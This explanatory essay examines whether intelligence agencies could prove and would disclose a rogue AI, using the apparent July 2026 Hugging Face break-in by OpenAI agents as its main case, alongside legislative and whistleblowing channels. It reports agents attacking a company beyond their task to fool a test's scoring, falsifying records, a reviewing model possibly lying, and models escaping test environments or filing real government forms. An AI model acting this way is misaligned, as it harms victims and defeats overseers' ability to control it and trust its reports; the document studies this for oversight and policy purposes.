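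Disbelief only partly explains the defeat. Many MPs accepted that the Syrian government had used sarin but thought British strikes would make the war worse, or wanted to wait for UN inspectors. But the memory of Iraq made it harder to persuade anyone with a carefully worded letter, even though the letter's main conclusion has held up well. If the same committee announced that a rogue AI was "highly likely" to be active, MPs might again accept the evidence but refuse to shut down data centres.

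### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted the warning

Some people also doubted the 2022 warnings about Ukraine because they remembered Iraq. Dylan and Maguire write that many assumed Western governments were again spinning ambiguous intelligence for political ends. Officials withheld most of the raw intelligence, so sceptics had little to examine.

On 3 February the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, told reporters about Russia's plan for a fake massacre video. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for the evidence, Price replied that he had just delivered it. Lee answered that a statement by Price wasn't evidence, and brought up Iraq's missing weapons and the assurances that Kabul would not fall. Price offered nothing that an outsider could check, saying the government had to protect its sources and methods. He suggested that people who doubted the government could "find solace"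 in what Russia was saying.

Allied intelligence services had much better access than Lee, yet some were still unconvinced. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) describes how French military intelligence followed the Russian build-up closely but expected Moscow to choose another option, because conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost". That estimate was right, but the French wrongly assumed that Moscow would weigh the risks as they did, a mistake called mirror imaging. Intelligence from NATO allies persuaded them only on the evening before the attack. The following month the head of the service, General Eric Vidaud, lost his post, and press reports attributed this to his "insufficient" briefing on the threat.

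Just before Russia invaded Ukraine, Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, reportedly told CIA director William Burns that there would be no invasion. Kahl was in Ukraine when it began. Ukrainian officials expected any fighting to centre on the eastern Donbas region and thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion. President Zelensky's advisers also considered a full invasion irrational. The Americans had damaged their own case by giving likely dates for an attack, first 20 January and then 16 February, that turned out to be wrong.

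Mirror imaging could be a worse problem with AI, because a system may have aims that no person would think worth the trouble. If an analyst had reported in mid-July 2026 that AI agents were attacking a well-known company to fool a test's marking system, the report would have been largely right, but many officials would have looked for a more sensible explanation, such as a criminal gang.

### Proving that nobody gave the order

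To show that an AI acted without instructions, an investigator has to rule out an order from the operator, a hijacking by an outsider and a hidden trigger in the model. A victim's network records rarely help rule out any of these.

| Question | What network records can show | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the intruder automated? | Often yes, from its speed and the number of actions | The agents' own activity logs |
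| Which model was it? | Usually nothing certain | The operator's records |
| Whose machines did it start from? | Sometimes, if addresses or stolen passwords match | The operator's records |
| Did the operator order the attack? | Very little | The instructions and the rest of the operator's messages |
| Did an outsider hijack the agent? | Very little | Everything the agent read before it acted |
| Did somebody plant a trigger? | Nothing | The training records and the model itself |

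The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case in which people obtained most of these records. It only partly shows what an intelligence agency would face, because the operator was an American company that decided to cooperate.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows how much a capable victim could work out alone. The company examined more than 17,000 recorded events and correctly concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion, but it did not know which model the agents used. It wrote that the "attacker" had perhaps disabled a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely downloadable model without any. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

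Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, noticed that the intruder searched cybersecurity datasets and ignored anything a human attacker could sell. This made an ordinary thief less likely. But a spy, a researcher or a rival company might also have wanted those datasets, so the intruder's choice of data couldn't establish that no human was directing it.

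OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer and asked whether the intruder had affected its data. If an agency had asked that day whether OpenAI's agents were responsible, the company could have denied it in good faith. An operator's denial is therefore weak evidence that a person was behind an attack.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July while investigating an alert on its own systems. Its technical report describes finding Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and an account on an outside service that OpenAI had linked to the agents. Each company held records that the other had not seen, so the match was strong evidence that they were investigating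 the same event.

The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible and that it had been testing their hacking ability at the time. People had good reason to believe this, because a company has little to gain by confessing to a break-in it didn't commit. They had less reason to believe OpenAI's claim that its staff had not intended the attack, because that claim helped the company.

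### What the outside investigators could establish

OpenAI then let in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Three of their researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. The company gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

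METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' instructions did not call for the attack on Hugging Face. Each agent was told to exploit one particular flaw in a target program, and that it would fail if it used another method. Agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then joined the attack. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that the agents in its records had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, which makes it unlikely that a hidden person was directing them.

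Many agents took requests and assignments from other agents, and they may have understood these as instructions. This could be partly because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some cases. Taking instructions from another agent wouldn't change the answer under the US agencies' definition, because that agent is neither the operator nor a hostile party.

METR acknowledged limits on what it could establish. OpenAI chose the dates, had to agree to the questions, and could remove unpublished information from the report. METR said that nothing else important to the conclusions had been removed, except where the text noted it. METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. It also couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, so it couldn't test how the model behaved under different instructions.

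Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records, and METR could not rule out others it had missed. It also had too much material for three people to read, so it relied heavily on AI for the analysis, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on that model. METR caught the model making mistakes and adopting the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied.

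OpenAI and METR gave different accounts of the agents' motive, even with the agents' reasoning available. OpenAI wrote in July that the agents had wanted the answers to the test. METR concluded that they could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. An agency with only a few intercepted messages would have much weaker evidence for any explanation of a rogue AI's aims.

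The investigation did not satisfy everyone. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's own report omits the exact prompt. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why the investigators had only six days and no access to the main model. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, on the forum LessWrong, argued that nobody should call the investigation independent, since OpenAI controlled the terms and could refuse access next time. Others praised OpenAI for opening its records at all. Two senators then wrote to the company for answers, and one asked about the restrictions on the investigators, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

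These critics objected that they had to trust OpenAI about anything outside the records it chose to share. They could object without believing that a person had secretly ordered the attack. An intelligence agency would have to ask for more trust than OpenAI did, because it would normally show outsiders much less.

### How much an agency could prove from outside

An agency that watched only the victims could probably prove that an AI was active, and perhaps where it came from, but not that nobody was directing it. It would need the laboratory's messages or, better, an implant on the operator's machines to prove that last point. An implant might supply the same kind of evidence that METR had, but the agency would be very reluctant to publish that evidence.

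Some invented numbers show how the case could build up. Suppose analysts think that one in 50 autonomous break-ins has no person behind it, so the odds are 1 to 49. Each new clue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more often the clue appears when nobody is in charge than when somebody is:

final odds = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

If an intruder's lack of interest in anything that could be sold has a likelihood ratio of 10, it raises the chance that nobody is in charge from 2 percent to about 17 percent. Adding intercepted messages in which engineers ask each other how the agent got out, with a ratio of 20, would raise it to about 80 percent. Adding matching instructions and logs, with a ratio of 50, would take it above 99 percent.

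This multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent. A laboratory that wanted to disguise an attack as an accident could fake both the worried messages and the logs, and the analysts would then treat one deception as two independent clues. They would want at least one clue that the laboratory could not have faked.

The Hugging Face case suggests that a victim could corroborate an agency's evidence. Before telling the victim what it had seen, the agency could ask for an unpublished detail, such as which passwords the intruder had stolen. If the answer matched the agency's evidence, each would have confirmed the other's account, and the victim could publish its own without exposing the agency's source. This would corroborate the break-in and perhaps its origin. To corroborate that nobody had instructed the AI to break in, the agency would still need the operator to open its records,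 preferably to investigators the operator didn't choose.

METR wants something like this to become routine. It thinks companies should log such incidents and have independent researchers conduct, or at least review, the investigation of the worst ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A Chinese military laboratory is unlikely to agree to such an investigation. If the agency had copied the AI's weights, it could run the model on a sealed network and show independent experts that the model attacks other computers without being told to. This would make an accident more plausible, but would not show what instructions the model had received on the day of the attack.

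### False alarms and convenient claims

Agencies also have to consider whether their next warning will be believed. Gustafson and colleagues describe a general dilemma in which people will ignore analysts who warn too readily, but analysts who wait for certainty may warn too late for anyone to act. They note that the 2022 disclosures helped restore the reputation of American and British intelligence because the main prediction came true. They also criticise later releases of intelligence held with only low or medium confidence, since publishing false claims would lose the trust that the agencies had regained.

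A single false alarm could lead a hospital to ignore the next warning. Suppose disconnecting its computers costs $1 million and an attack would cost $5 million. Disconnecting is then worthwhile only if the hospital thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the warning is right. A hospital that puts the chance at 30 percent will disconnect. If a false alarm lowers its estimate to 15 percent, it will ignore the next warning, even if the agency's evidence is much better the second time.

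An agency could be right about the danger from a rogue AI and still lose trust. Suppose it announces that an AI with no operator is breaking into hospital computer systems, and police later arrest three people who had been directing it. The break-ins were real and the advice to change passwords was sound, but journalists would probably report that the agency had been wrong about a rogue AI. The agency could limit this damage by separating its claim that AI agents are almost certainly attacking hospitals, which is all hospitals need to know to act, from its less confident claim that nobody is directing them.

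Governments would also have selfish reasons to claim that an AI had escaped human control. A state that had attacked another country's power stations could say that its AI had escaped and that nobody was to blame. States already disguise their operations. Dylan and Maguire mention Russian hackers who used Iranian groups' servers or posed as criminals. The US government might also accuse a Chinese laboratory of losing control of an AI in order to discredit it, or exaggerate evidence of a rogue AI to gain new powers over American companies.

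People would be right to be skeptical of a claim that suited the government making it. The US government would be more believable if it announced that an American company's AI was loose, since this would hurt its own industry. But governments seem more willing to expose a rival's accident than their own, so the cases most likely to become public may also be the ones that foreigners have most reason to doubt. Officials with evidence against a Chinese laboratory might do better to share it first with a country that has no dispute with China, and let hospitals there check their own logs.

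## Could a sighting stay secret?

An agency can keep a rogue AI secret only while nobody else finds it and nobody with access to the evidence makes it public. People who expect disclosure often argue that too many others would know for the secret to last, even if agencies preferred silence. People who expect secrecy reply that only agencies can see into some of the places where a rogue AI might appear, such as a foreign military network, and that legislators can't demand evidence they have never heard of.

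### What companies can see

A developer can often tell from its own records whether a person directed an AI's actions. Anthropic did this with a spying campaign that used its model Claude, and published a report on it in November 2025. It had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping it. It banned the accounts, warned the victims and told the authorities. Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They had told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company, aimed it at about 30 organisations, and got into a few of them.

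Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the hacking campaign, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so this was not a rogue AI. Chinese state hackers are an obvious target for the NSA, which may have been watching the same campaign. But the public heard about it from Anthropic, a private company, two months after Anthropic noticed it. Anthropic had no spy to protect, and it had read the hackers' instructions on its own servers. It still left out details, such as internet addresses, that would have let others look for the same intruders, and some security researchers complained that they couldn't check its account.

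Security companies learn about attacks by investigating victims' networks. In February 2013 the American company Mandiant traced thefts from 141 organisations to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. US officials had been following the unit for years without naming it in public. In December 2020 FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network and discovered that Russian spies had tampered with updates to SolarWinds software, which is widely used to manage networks. The spies had been inside several US government departments for months, apparently without the NSA noticing.

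These companies can't see everything either. Anthropic could watch the hackers because they were using its service. If they had downloaded a model and run it on their own machines, no developer would have seen their instructions. Developers also wouldn't see what a model did after it copied its weights to rented servers.

Developers also miss some of what their own models do. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor these tests, because the tests produce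 more data than people can read.

People affected by an AI's actions may not realise that an AI is involved. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had told to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. Another of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October and complained about the delay.

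An intelligence agency comes closest to being the only outside observer when it can see inside a closed foreign laboratory or a military network, or when it intercepts officials discussing an accident. A local security company might also see part of such an incident. But a Chinese company that found a rogue AI agent in a Chinese hospital's systems would have strong reasons to tell Beijing first and wait for permission to say more.

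### Reports that go into government

The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 ends with three practices on reporting: "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly". According to Hoefer, it creates channels for developers to report near-misses as well as control incidents to the three agencies.

The guidance also recommends that developers set up channels for receiving outside reports. An agency such as the NSA that detected an escape could use one to tell an American developer about it, and the developer could then announce the escape as its own finding.

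Political pressure on developers is growing. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures.

But these channels mostly carry information into the government. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides for a NIST workshop that May, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes information sharing as a two-way exchange and incident reporting as typically "uni-directional", from industry to an authority. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's bulletin on the workshop's results, lists incident information sharing as an area for future work. NIST also wants to clarify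 responsibilities among developers, deployers and users, a list that leaves out intelligence agencies.

Some laws oblige the government to pass on a little of what it receives. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies that run essential services to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. It also requires CISA to share the reports with other federal agencies and publish anonymised findings every quarter. CISA was supposed to finish the detailed rule by September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In November the rule was still waiting for White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

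A law California passed in 2025 applies more directly to rogue AI. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary every year. The public might therefore learn that developers had reported such incidents without learning which models were involved.

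Companies will probably insist on this kind of confidentiality. A useful report explains what failed and when the engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. If the government promises secrecy to get candid reports, it will have to protect what companies tell it as well as its own sources.

### What legislators can find out

The National Security Act requires American intelligence agencies to keep the Senate and House intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant failures. If agencies interpreted this duty broadly, about 40 legislators and their staff would probably hear about a confirmed rogue AI.

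The Act also lets officials limit what they report out of "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and other "exceptionally sensitive matters". The duty to report concerns intelligence activities, so an agency might tell the committees about an implant in a Chinese laboratory without mentioning everything the implant had picked up. The committees can ask for more, but they need to know what to ask about. If the AI was part of a covert action, the president can in extraordinary circumstances limit the briefing to eight congressional leaders.

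Legislators who do hear about a sighting can't simply announce it. As a member of the intelligence committee, Senator Ron Wyden learned that the government was using a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. In May 2011 he told the Senate that when people found out, "they will be stunned and they will be angry", but he couldn't say what they would find out. The public learned of the bulk collection in June 2013, from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists.

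The Senate committee can vote to publish classified information, but if the president objects, the full Senate has to decide. The Senate appears never to have overruled a president on this. A single member could also read a secret aloud in Congress. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court held the next year that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for doing so. A senator who did the same with evidence of rogue AI could still lose a committee seat and access to any later evidence.

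Both committees worked on new rules in 2026. When the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its annual bill in July, its chairman, Rick Crawford, said that the "concealed nature" of intelligence work gave the committee a greater responsibility to oversee it rigorously. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the bill would give the intelligence agencies' inspector general new authorities, and that the committee debated it behind closed doors. The Senate version would have agencies notify the committees of certain declassifications, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). That would help legislators follow what agencies release, but it wouldn't alert them to a sighting that an agency had kept secret.

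Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from the two houses of Parliament, has limited powers. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the agencies must answer its requests unless a minister vetoes the disclosure. The committee generally can't look into an ongoing operation unless the government agrees, and a hunt for a rogue AI might last for years.

The committee also has to send its reports to the prime minister before publishing them, and the prime minister can remove sensitive passages. In October 2019 it gave Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference in British politics. He did not clear it before the general election that December, and the public could not read it until July 2020. A nine-month delay would be far too long for a report on a rogue AI that was still spreading.

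### Whistleblowers and leakers

A 1998 law lets an American intelligence officer who thinks an agency is hiding something take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to Congress's intelligence committees.

An officer worried about secrecy would have trouble with the legal definition of an urgent concern, which covers serious problems and violations of law in an intelligence activity but excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An agency's lawyers could argue that whether to reveal a rogue AI is a matter of policy. The officer would have a better case if officials had lied to the committees or deliberately withheld a material fact from them, because the definition includes both.

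Officials have used the definition to withhold a complaint from Congress before. In August 2019 an inspector general judged that a complaint about President Trump's phone call with President Zelensky was credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence did not forward it, because Justice Department lawyers advised that the call was not an intelligence activity under his authority. Congress received it in late September, after news reports and weeks of pressure. Officials could raise the same objection to a complaint about an AI that escaped from a private laboratory.

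A whistleblower who wants to approach the committees directly must first get instructions on how to do it securely. The Senate's 2026 bill would require agencies to give these instructions within seven days, so officials could not stall a complaint by failing to reply. In Britain, officers may, without breaking their duty of secrecy, take a concern to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who scrutinises GCHQ's equities process. Both routes take the concern to other people with clearances, who may agree with the agency.

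Leaking to a journalist is a crime in both countries, but it is the quickest way around an agency that refuses to speak. The likelihood of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. If each of N people has a chance p of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak in t years is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺᵗ

In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes used three secrets that had come out, including the NSA surveillance Snowden exposed, to estimate the chance that any one person who knows a secret will leak it in a given year. His lowest estimate was about four in a million. At that rate, a sighting known to 60 people would have about a 0.25 percent chance of leaking within ten years. If 30,000 people knew, the chance would be about 70 percent.

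Grimes used only secrets that were exposed, so his leak rate may be too high for well-kept ones. But an officer who believed that an escaped AI endangered everyone, including the officer's own family, would have a much stronger motive to leak than most people with a secret. If one such person in a thousand leaked each year, even the secret shared by 60 people would have a 45 percent chance of coming out within ten years. Agencies can limit how many people know, but this becomes harder once they need engineers, lawyers and foreign partners to help stop the system.

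A leak may also fail to settle whether a sighting happened. Snowden supplied documents that journalists could examine and that officials eventually acknowledged. If an anonymous source only told a newspaper that the NSA had seen a rogue AI, readers would have just the source's claim, which the agency would neither confirm nor deny.

### When Congress orders a release

Congress can also pass a law that forces agencies to publish what they know about a particular subject. The COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023 is a good test of how well this works because it had such broad support. The Senate passed it without objection, the House passed it 419 to 0, and President Biden signed it on 20 March.

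The Act gave the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to declassify "any and all information" about possible links between the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the origin of the pandemic. Congress asked specifically about the institute's work for the Chinese army and about any researchers there who fell ill in autumn 2019, including their names, symptoms and roles, the dates they became sick, and whether they had worked with coronaviruses. The director could remove only what was necessary to protect sources and methods.

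Avril Haines, the director who had to carry this out, had complained to Congress about over-classification the year before. Her office published a ten-page report on 23 June, a few days late. It confirmed that several researchers, whom it did not name, had been ill that autumn, with some symptoms that were consistent with COVID-19 but could have had other causes. According to the report, the institute had worked with the Chinese army on some projects, but the agencies knew of no virus there that could have started the pandemic. The agencies still disagreed about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

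Critics, including Senator Josh Hawley, one of the Act's sponsors, thought this fell well short of the law, because Congress had asked for the intelligence itself and the agencies had supplied only a summary. Readers couldn't see the intercepts or informants' reports, if there were any, or judge their quality.

Haines's office may have had little more it could safely release. Naming the sick researchers might have pointed to an informant or a particular set of medical records. Biden had also warned when he signed the Act that he would carry it out consistently with his constitutional power to withhold information that would harm national security. An outsider can't tell how much of the lack of detail came from caution and how much from a lack of evidence. In January 2025 the CIA announced that it now leaned towards a laboratory origin, with low confidence, and again did not publish the intelligence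 behind its view.

A similar law on rogue AI would probably produce a similar document, with the agencies' conclusions and disagreements but few of the intercepts. It would at least establish whether the agencies had seen anything. However, Congress passed the Origin Act three years after a pandemic that everybody knew about. If a rogue AI had stayed inside a foreign laboratory, legislators outside the intelligence committees would not know of anything to ask about.

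### Which sightings would come out

The table gives rough judgments, assuming that the agency itself says nothing.

| What the agency has seen | Who else might know | What would probably become public |
|---|---|---|
| An AI attacking hospitals in several countries | The hospitals, security companies, hosts | The attacks within days, but perhaps not for months that nobody was directing them |
| Copied weights running quietly on rented servers | The host, if it looks, and the developer, if it noticed the copying | Probably the copies eventually, though a system that paid its bills might go unnoticed for a long time |
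| An escape from an American company's test | Staff, outside investigators, perhaps California officials | Probably the whole incident, through the company or an employee |
| An AI loose only inside a closed foreign laboratory | The laboratory's staff and its government | Possibly nothing for years |
| An AI loose on a foreign military network | A small number of officers | Possibly nothing for decades |
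| The agency's own AI attacking the wrong target | The operators, and victims who don't know where it came from | The damage, but not necessarily its origin |

In several of these cases, the public would learn that something had happened but not that a rogue AI had done it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI admitted that the agents responsible were its own. If they had belonged to a Chinese military laboratory, people might still blame criminals, and an American agency that knew the truth could choose not to correct them.

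An agency would find it hard to conceal a rogue AI for long if the AI did great damage in many countries, because many others would investigate. An AI that was only gathering passwords, or copying itself in preparation for something later, could stay secret much longer. A warning at that stage might also do more good, because defenders would still have time to act.

If officials expect a security company to publish evidence of a rogue AI within a month, they have reasons both to speak first and to wait. Speaking first gives away less when the secret is about to come out anyway, and it spares them from having to explain later why they kept quiet. But they could also wait for the company, since its announcement wouldn't expose their source. Waiting is much harder to justify if the AI will be breaking into hospitals during that month.

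### Proposals for a rule

No bill or published proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to require an intelligence agency to release its own sightings of rogue AI, or even to review them for release by a deadline. The closest proposals concern reports from companies.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. AllMind's *US lawmaker introduces bill to require AI companies to report critical incidents* says they would have seven days, and that the reports would cover a model's attempts to evade human oversight. The Commerce Department would then have to notify Congress, but not the public, of the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

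Moran and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, after the Hugging Face attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, the Department of Homeland Security could, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence, order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models and to report incidents. An agency's sighting could therefore lead to a shutdown order, which would alert the company that something was wrong, and customers would notice that the model had stopped working. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that the bill would also require forensic records to be preserved, which investigators could later use to check what officials said at the time.

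Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* aims to improve how incidents are tracked and processed. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) supports an incident-reporting regime because, he argues, the recent escapes came from faulty test environments, which companies could have prevented by following years-old cybersecurity standards. If he is right, shared reports about ordinary mistakes would prevent many escapes, and an agency that hid a foreign laboratory's mistake would deprive American laboratories of a useful lesson.

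In December 2023, Congress passed a defence law requiring agencies to send their records on unidentified aerial phenomena to the National Archives and to publish each one within 25 years unless the president certifies that it must stay secret. A similar rule for rogue AI would need a much shorter deadline, because a warning that came 25 years late would be useless. It could require agencies to tell the intelligence committees about a sighting within days, so that the committees would at least know to ask about it, and to publish the bare fact of the sighting within a year, with the same exception for the president.
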